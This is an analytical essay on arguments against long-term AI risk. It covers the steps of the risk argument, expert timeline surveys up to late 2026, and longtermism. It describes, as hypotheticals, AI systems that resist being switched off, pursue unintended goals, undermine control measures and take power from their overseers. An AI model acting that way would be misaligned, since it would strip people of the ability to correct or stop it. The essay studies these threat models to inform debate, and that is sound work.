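# Arguments for dismissing long-term AI risk, and how they have changed

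## What critics are asked to accept, and the ways to refuse it

Since the early decades of computing, some researchers have warned that machines more capable than people could escape human control, and others have replied that nobody needs to worry about it yet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the warning to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, and finds that experts still disagree. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others answer that artificial intelligence (AI) will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

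The argument for long-term AI risk, or the risk argument for short, has three steps. Developers may build very capable AI, the AI may pursue goals people did not intend, and a catastrophe that nobody can undo may follow. Safety advocates think this argument gives a reason to act now, while critics think that at least one step fails or that the argument gives no such reason. Many critics think AI is dangerous in other ways, and some safety advocates run the companies that build it.

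### The argument in five steps

Advocates divide the argument into steps differently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) analyses a version with two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Five steps are enough to distinguish the points at which critics reject the argument.

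1. Developers will build AI that outperforms people at work that brings power.
2. Some of that AI may pursue goals nobody intended.
3. Such a system would have reason to resist correction.
4. It could succeed, and the result would be a catastrophe with no way back.
5. Work done now lowers the danger.

Discussions of the first step often use two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is a system far better than people at nearly all of it. A common example of how quickly AI might move from one to the other is AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days was stronger than any human player. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence,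 uses this example to suggest that there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike much intellectual work. Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't require superintelligence. It requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and accurately model what they would gain from power over people. Showing that no machine will ever be superhuman at everything would therefore not refute Carlsmith's version.

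Misalignment, the subject of the second step, means that a system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. Collecting the coin and reaching that spot had worked equally well in training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. The fault can also lie in the instruction, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Hardly anyone disputes that misalignment happens, but critics do dispute how severe it will be. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned. The risk argument requires goals so far from the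 intended ones that a system would accept human disempowerment to achieve them, and small laboratory failures do not establish that.

Advocates explain the resistance in the third step by instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to stay running and to gain resources. In MIRI's example, a system has the goal of moving a ball up a hill. The ball is less likely to reach the top if someone switches the system off, so a system that can plan has reason to treat that person as an obstacle, even if it has no fear of death. Thorstad replies that advocates conflate claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help with most goals, and a stronger one is that most intelligent agents will seek it. The argument needs a still stronger claim, that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad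 with many goals, but Thorstad would still not rob a bank, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. Whether the same is true of a machine depends on whether it has any such competing concerns, and so on how badly misaligned it is.

The usual example for the fourth step is chess. A person who plays the program Stockfish cannot say which move will prove fatal but can be fairly sure of losing. Advocates apply the same reasoning to the world at large, where a misaligned system would work against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. The world differs from a chessboard in a way that favours the critics, since people choose what a system is allowed to access. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose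 AI* (2026) that a misaligned system can stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. A customer-service chatbot also lacks the openings that a system with access to cloud computing has. If the safeguards fail on a large enough scale, the outcome is an existential catastrophe. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, although Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues prefer to keep the term for extinction in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

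These four steps amount to a forecast. The fifth turns it into a reason to act, but Carlsmith leaves it out, setting aside the question of which interventions are available. One example is the "off switch" that MIRI wants governments to create for the development of the most advanced AI. Officials would have to track down the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and settle who gives the order, all before they needed to use it. Advocates disagree about what else would help. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could find a safe way to align superintelligence, while Bengio and colleagues see potentially promising directions in technical research.

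A person can accept the argument without being certain of any step. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and in 2021 he arrived at roughly 5 per cent for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. A year later his estimate was above 10 per cent. MIRI's research leadership puts extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Estimates can differ this much even when nobody rejects a step outright. Someone who gives each of the first four steps an 80 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends at about 41 per cent, while someone who gives each 50 per cent ends at about 6.

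### Misuse by people and loss of control

Misuse and misalignment are different dangers, but it is easy to ask about one and get an answer about the other. Swoboda and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers had an AI system designed to find medicines generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known agent. The system did what its users wanted. This kind of misuse requires a capable AI and a person with bad intentions, but the AI doesn't have to be misaligned or resist correction. A more obedient system would only be more useful to such a person.

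Loss of control is different from misuse. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A common reply is that AI is just a tool and the real danger is the people who hold it. That is reasonable as a reply about misuse, but as a reply about loss of control it assumes that the system will keep behaving like a tool, which is the point in dispute. The opposite mistake is to treat a solution to loss of control as a solution to misuse. A reliable off button would address much of the worry about loss of control, but it wouldn't prevent misuse by a government or gang that owned the button.

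Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify scenarios in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone by who intended it: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. These categories can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control when people passively cede control to machines, as well as when AI systems undermine control measures, and adds that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a sudden takeover from a slower route, in which AI-driven damage to economic and political structures accumulates until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The five steps describe only the case where a system works against its overseers, so a critic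 who refutes them has answered the best-known argument for existential risk from AI but would need a separate reply to the slower route.

### Three senses of "long-term"

People on both sides have meant at least three things by calling the danger "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed how writers on AI and society used the word and found that they mixed several scales, sometimes within a single definition. One author, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

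A danger can be long-term in three senses. The plainest is that it is far off in time, which is what the computer scientist Andrew Ng had in mind when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The second is that its effects last. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention applications that use large amounts of data and are already changing what people expect of privacy, with consequences that may persist for generations. The third is that the danger matters chiefly to people not yet born. This sense owes much to longtermism, the view that the interests of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

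A risk can be long-term in one of these senses but not in others. If an AI system killed everyone ten years from now, the disaster would be near in time and permanent in effect, and it would harm people already alive. Some of the confusion comes from the advocates' vocabulary. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", where "longterm" describes what would be lost and doesn't specify when. Carlsmith chose 2070 as a cut-off because many readers, or their children, should live to see whether the forecast came true.

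Confusion on this point has misdirected real debates. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon as evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the risk argument famous. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom did not assume in his argument that superintelligence was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about the fifth step, that is, about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem today.

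### Five ways to refuse

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) and the online list *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* catalogue objections at length. Most of these objections are one of five types, or a mixture.

| Way of refusing | What it attacks | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Deny a step | Whichever step the critic names | The other steps, though one broken link is enough |
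| Put the danger far in the future | The date of the first step, and so the "now" in the fifth | Misalignment, resistance and success |
| Rank it below other problems | The priority that the work deserves | All five steps |
| Call it untestable | The grounds for believing the second, third and fourth steps | Whether those steps are true |
| Distrust the people making it | The credibility of the witnesses | All five steps |

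Critics can refute the argument outright only by denying one of its steps. The online list groups these denials by the step they reject: superintelligence will not arrive, it could not take over, it would not want to, or somebody will solve alignment in time. It also includes a rarer position, which accepts the rest of the argument but holds that an AI takeover would be good rather than catastrophic.

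Dismissing a danger because it is far off requires a further premise. If the danger is fifty years away and the remedy takes sixty, work should already have begun, so the critic must also hold that the work can wait or that nobody can usefully begin. A critic can also believe every step of the argument and still rank the danger below other problems, but that ranking depends on a comparison of sizes and costs. Critics often combine the two positions. The magazine *Noema* introduced *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, by placing extinction "in the distant future" and warning that attention to it may keep people from dealing with AI's dangers today. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the same complaint about attention, but she also said she did not believe that a superintelligent system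 would fail to care about human values. That denial bears on the second step and deserves a separate answer.

Critics who call the argument untestable are objecting to a lack of evidence, but a claim that nobody can test gives no assurance of safety either. Parts of the argument can be tested, and Uuk and colleagues had 19 studies to grade. Another reason to reject the argument is distrust of the people making it. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, for example, has questioned the credibility of people who first praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. That is a fair reason for readers who cannot check the steps themselves to trust those people less, but it doesn't affect whether a system trained to fetch coins would learn to fetch coins.

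### Rejecting the argument and waving it away

Rejecting the risk argument after study means stating it in a form its advocates accept and explaining which step fails and why. A critic who merely dismisses it leaves out one or both parts. Thorstad's paper is a good example of rejection after study. It sets out Carlsmith's six premises almost word for word, notes several that a critic might deny, picks instrumental convergence, and says exactly how much stronger that thesis must be to support the argument. Thorstad may still be wrong. Part of the paper's case against severe misalignment is that the chatbot GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research, but MIRI had already argued that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. The two sides have at least reached a specific question, which is whether a system that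 can say what people value will act on it. A critic who argues carefully in one paper may also argue differently elsewhere. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 blog post by Thorstad as an example of the complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms.

The same test applies to advocates, who should be able to state an objection in words its author would accept and say where it goes wrong. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), written from within the safety field, goes further than most by setting out the case for concern and then looking for gaps in it. One gap is that a system may work towards a goal without seizing every means to it. For example, a machine could behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable and never think of manipulating everybody's brains. For each gap, Grace describes what the world would look like if the gap mattered, which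 gives both sides something to check. MIRI's *The Problem* is more mixed. It directly addresses the hopeful argument that a superintelligence would gain by trading with humans, replying that trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger has less to gain from overpowering it. But it also attributes other people's lower estimates of the danger partly to availability bias, and says the industry's alignment efforts often look like a fig leaf against regulation. Both remarks may be true, but neither shows that a critic's objection is wrong.

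## The argument that the danger is too far away

The claim that dangerous AI is too far off to worry about rests on two premises. One is about when it will arrive, and the other is easy to leave out.

1. AGI is decades away, or further.
2. Nobody can do useful work on its dangers until it is near.
3. So nobody needs to work on them now.

Andrew Ng gave both premises in a February 2015 interview, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he says he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, with people dying there, but working on that today would achieve nothing. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".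 He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) that Ng accepted there that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, but the danger he took seriously was to people's jobs.

Ng had a technical reason for the long date. Translation programs had by then processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". This conclusion also supports the premise about useful work, since it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone has invented it.

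Stuart Russell objected to Ng's comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). The comparison is persuasive partly because nobody is about to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and universities already spend heavily on making AI more capable. Russell thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This is a fair correction about where the field is heading, but it is a weaker answer to Ng's doubt that anyone could do useful work on the problem. Engineers already know what people need to breathe, and Ng's complaint was that nobody knew the equivalent for AI.

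### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, asked experts when we would achieve superintelligence. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces, used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never.

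Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and presented the result as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell was among the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and was surprised that this counted as a lack of concern. Bostrom, too, thought that surveys of experts put too little weight on late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that the same figures would have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

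They also denied that the poll contradicted the surveys Bostrom had used. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Someone who held that view in 2016 would naturally have ticked "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, a harder target, and so would someone who agreed with Ng that it might take a thousand years. The poll put both in the same category, although their forecasts imply very different amounts of time to prepare.

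Dafoe and Russell mainly objected to inferring "no need to worry" from "more than 25 years". They wrote that, by the same reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni's published response, dated 2 November 2016, did not address the comparison. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said "time will tell" about the remaining differences.

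### Comparing arrival with preparation

Some advocates had accepted a late date from the start. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, December 2014), two of them wrote that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin because they thought the research and the coordination between institutions would take several decades. Their case did not depend on human-level AI arriving within two decades.

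Russell gives the example of a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. If astronomers found one, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to act, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to build.

In both examples, waiting is safe only if the preparation would still finish before the danger arrives. If the preparation takes equally long whenever it starts, starting ten years later means finishing ten years later, which raises the chance that AGI arrives first. A critic who recommends waiting therefore needs to estimate how long the preparation takes as well as when AGI will arrive. Etzioni's poll produced only dates. Ng held that work started early would achieve nothing, in which case the length of the preparation doesn't matter.

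Astronomers would know the date of the asteroid's collision, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so people have to allow for its arriving soon. Dafoe and Russell give the example of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The first test of an atomic bomb was still nearly twelve years away, and one famous mistake is little evidence of how often eminent sceptics are wrong. But it does show that a leading expert's confidence that something is remote can be very unreliable, even the day before someone has the crucial idea.

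### What AI researchers forecast

Using the rule requires a forecast. The largest and longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI venues. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts them. Respondents are to assume that science continues without major disruption.

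In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe how they estimated dates from researchers' opinions in the 2023 survey. They gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability at each date. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 replied, roughly 15 per cent when undeliverable addresses are excluded. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about risk, the team paid people to take part and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

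The forecast hardly changed at first. The 352 respondents in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061, and the 738 in 2022 gave it an even chance by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and respondents gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027. The title of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the forecast moved earlier again.

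These dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for dates put the even chance 17 years away, while those who were given dates and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Asked a similar question about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, respondents put the even chance at 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task in 2047 would need another 69 years to do every job, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging the answers involves further judgements.

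There are also reasons to doubt that the respondents know much about the future, even if they know a lot about AI. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast date for machines that can do everything moved 13 years closer, but across 32 specific tasks the average shift was only one year, and 11 of the tasks moved further away. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Both forecasts were far too slow. Experts still disagreed widely in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent.

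The sample may also be biased, though not clearly in one direction. Researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to publish in it and so to receive the survey. But people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample might have given an earlier date. Grace treats all these forecasts as rough estimates.

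Rough estimates are enough for this calculation. Under the 2023 forecast, a 24-year preparation begun that year would finish in 2047 and have an even chance of being too late. Even a four-year preparation would have a one in ten chance of being too late. To reduce the chance to one in ten for a 24-year preparation, someone would have had to begin in 2003.

The 24-year preparation would still have had more than a one in ten chance of being late under the much later dates for the full automation of labour, which a critic might prefer. The respondents who gave those dates put the chance of full automation by 2037 at 10 per cent. Dangerous systems could also come earlier, since Carlsmith's version of the risk argument doesn't require machines that are better than people at everything.

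Nobody knows whether the preparation takes 24 years. If it takes two, the 2023 respondents' forecasts gave critics good reason to wait a while. But a critic who says the forecasts are too unreliable to act on cannot also use them to show there is plenty of time.

### Timelines in late 2026

Forecasts have become much shorter since then, at least among people who follow the field closely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), for example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check, together with signs that AI was already speeding up AI research.

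Much of the evidence for that speed-up comes from METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

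This is among the shortest published timelines, and it deserves some caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of so large an acceleration by November at under 4 per cent. The group says its explanation of why the model was wrong is highly preliminary. Its methods give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, and one of them relies on AI workers' reports of their own productivity, which may be too high. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. However, the model was wrong because it predicted too little acceleration, and that error does not support critics who think AGI is far away.

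The researcher Ege Erdil has a much longer timeline. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts that chance above 50 per cent. They agree that the difference between them is not huge, and that either way people need a workable plan for what is coming.

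The table repeats the calculation with these forecasts. The last column shows how long preparation would have to take to run past the stated date, and so have the stated probability of finishing too late.

| Forecast | Event | Chance and date | Length of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | 24 years from 2023 |
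| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | About 14 years from 2026 |
| Erdil, in Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | About 2 years from late 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Just over 1 year from late 2026 |

The rows are for different events, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, on Erdil's long timeline, 24 years of preparation starting today would end ten years after the median date for full automation. On the short timeline, a project that took as long as a master's degree would have roughly even odds of finishing too late.

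In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself, and Mowshowitz (2026) includes a section on sceptics in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a round-up of revised timelines. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates two views within predictions of imminent superintelligence, one about where AI is heading and one about how fast and how far it will go. Someone who accepts the direction but doubts the speed would expect more time than Lifland and colleagues do, but could return to Ng's position only by believing that the danger is very far off or that preparing for it will take very little time.

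### Whether early work is wasted

Ng's other premise has held up better than his timeline. If nobody knows how a dangerous system will work, researchers may spend years learning to make the wrong kind of machine safe. The asteroid example doesn't answer this objection, because people who want to deflect an asteroid already know what kind of object they are dealing with. A critic can accept the points above about preparation time and still argue that useful preparation can't begin until the design is known.

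One way to test this is to look at safety research from before 2020, when the systems of 2026 did not exist. The best-known success is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, a separate model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) credits the invention to Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI. He and colleagues published an influential version in 2017, with experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. Developers later used the method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers did not need to know that advanced AI would take the form of a chatbot, because people can compare two paragraphs much as they compare two clips of a simulated robot.

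So the premise that early work is bound to be useless is false, but a weaker version is still reasonable. RLHF is a single case that people remember because it worked, so it does not show how much other early research failed. It also did much to make language models useful as products, and it has not solved the problem that worries advocates. Christiano himself now thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

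Some preparation depends much less on how future AI is designed. Dafoe and Russell note that in 1960, long before anyone trained a modern neural network, Norbert Wiener clearly described the problem of a machine pursuing badly specified objectives, and that the problem was still unsolved when they wrote. Christiano wants AI companies to secure their models and research secrets against theft before they go further. Guarding a file takes much the same skills whatever it contains. Governments could also negotiate an agreement or learn to inspect data centres without knowing which algorithm will matter.

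AI researchers did not generally regard safety work as premature. In the 2016 survey, 47 per cent wanted the field to give it more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a later survey in which 68 per cent did. But the later survey's definition of safety included making present systems more robust, so many of the 68 per cent may not have been thinking of anything like superintelligence.

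The uncertainty about design matters most to people with long timelines. If Erdil's median is right, there may be time for another change of method as large as the one Ng expected, and some of today's research could become obsolete. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the systems will come out of the companies' current research within a year or so, and there is little reason to delay work until their design is clearer. Even on the long timeline, a critic would have to show that early work is too unlikely to carry over to be worth its cost. That is a poor argument against a small research programme, though it might be a good one against a vast programme.

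Another reason to think late work could be worth more than early work comes from the advocates' side. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. If they can, research that would take humans decades might take months, and the preparation time in the rule would shrink too. But people would first need to be able to trust those systems to make their successors safe. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to achieve that by the time a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

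## The argument that only future generations are affected

If AI becomes dangerous only in hundreds or thousands of years, as Ng thought it might, nobody alive today will suffer from it. Other critics reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the danger is so far off. They say the argument for worrying about AI risk depends on the trillions of people who might live in the future, so anyone who cares mainly about living people can ignore it. This objection combines three claims.

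1. The catastrophe would come after everyone now alive has died.
2. It would be bad mainly because future people would never be born.
3. The people who warn of it do so because they are longtermists.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has come close to making the claim about dates. According to PC Gamer, he said on a podcast in January 2026 that "God AI" would probably arrive some day, but on "biblical scales". He seems to have meant a single model that does everything, which is far more than Carlsmith's version of the risk argument requires. The warnings that critics were answering that year were about much earlier dates. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, an Anthropic safety researcher gave those odds for the next ten years. A former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic said on television that humanity might be gone in five.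 In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) told viewers not to worry about that, but he and the former employee were both talking about people now alive.

A critic can accept an early date for an AI catastrophe and still think the argument is mostly about the unborn. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, calculates risk by multiplying the chance of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by the vulnerability of what is exposed. He says the exposure is at most all human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out. He finds the debate frustrating and thinks more mundane losses are far more likely.

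The claim about motives is the most common of the three. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* that the hypothetical risks raised in the letter are "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism". The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly complained that parts of the community worried about AI had moved on from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*).

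Only the claim about dates, if true, would mean that living people are unaffected. Even if most of the loss lay in people who would never be born, it would still include the deaths of eight billion living people. Longtermists may be right or wrong about how AI will behave, whatever made them interested in the question.

### What longtermists believe

The philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes two versions of longtermism. On the weaker version, we should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. On the stronger, protecting them should be *the* key moral priority of our time. The best-known argument for giving future people so much weight has three premises: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and, other things being equal, a future with more good lives is better. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay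 to Prevent Catastrophes?* draws these premises from a 2021 paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill and from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

If all three premises are true, the loss from extinction would go far beyond the deaths of the people it killed. Many people reject the last premise. They think it matters to make people happy but not to create additional people who would be happy, and that nobody is worse off if a possible person never exists. Not all longtermists accept it either, and some care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that a large population exists to enjoy the future.

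Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* estimated that as many as 10<sup>38</sup> people could live in each century if humanity spread through space and ran simulated minds on planet-sized computers. As Bostrom (2026) recalls in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk, although every year of delay would mean the loss of a vast number of lives. A civilisation that starts late still gets most of the future it would lose by going extinct.

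The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that ideas like these have changed what some people mean by extinction. Torres and Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. What unites them, in Torres's account, is the hope of re-engineering humanity, colonising space and filling it with trillions of happy digital people. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three outcomes:

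- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever.
- **Final extinction:** it dies out and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction:** it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Torres argues that people with the TESCREAL outlook care only about final and normative extinction, and so could welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* if better beings replaced it. As evidence, Torres quotes Toby Ord's statement that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might "squander our legacy", and cites the Google co-founder Larry Page, who has called digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Ord's remark is compatible with caring deeply about the people alive now. But Torres has identified a real disagreement about what counts as success. Some advocates might consider it a triumph if conscious machines gradually replaced humanity, which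 most other people might consider a catastrophe, so it is reasonable to ask advocates what they are trying to preserve.

The disagreement matters much less for misaligned AI. Torres uses the standard example of a system that kills everyone in order to make paperclips. Someone who cares only about *Homo sapiens* and someone who cares only about the cosmic future would both want to prevent this, the first because humans would be gone and the second because their successor would be worthless. Torres also accepts that not everyone who signed a 2023 warning about extinction from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, holds TESCREAL views, but says that many notable signatories do. A warning doesn't have to depend on those views, or on any view about the value of trillions of digital people. In July 2026, for example, staff at several AI companies asked Washington to support international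 work on tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they singled out the danger of AI systems designing their successors faster than anyone could understand or control them.

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* offers a different defence, suggesting that Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy. Philosophers of every school use repugnant thought experiments, such as whether to tell a Nazi the truth about who is hiding in the basement. This is a good answer when Torres criticises a thought experiment, but a weaker one when Torres criticises Bostrom's claim that tiny reductions in extinction risk outweigh many certain deaths, because Bostrom made that claim in a paper about what the world's priorities should be.

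### How discounting works

Critics who don't want to argue about the moral value of possible people can discount future harms instead. Governments routinely discount when they compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. At an annual rate *r*, a harm *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> as much as the same harm today. A harm 100 years away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight at a rate of 1 per cent, and about 5 per cent of its weight at a rate of 3 per cent.

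| Annual rate | Weight after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | All future years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 61% | 37% | 100 years' worth |
| 3% | 74% | 23% | 5% | 33 years' worth |
| 7% | 51% | 3% | 0.1% | 14 years' worth |

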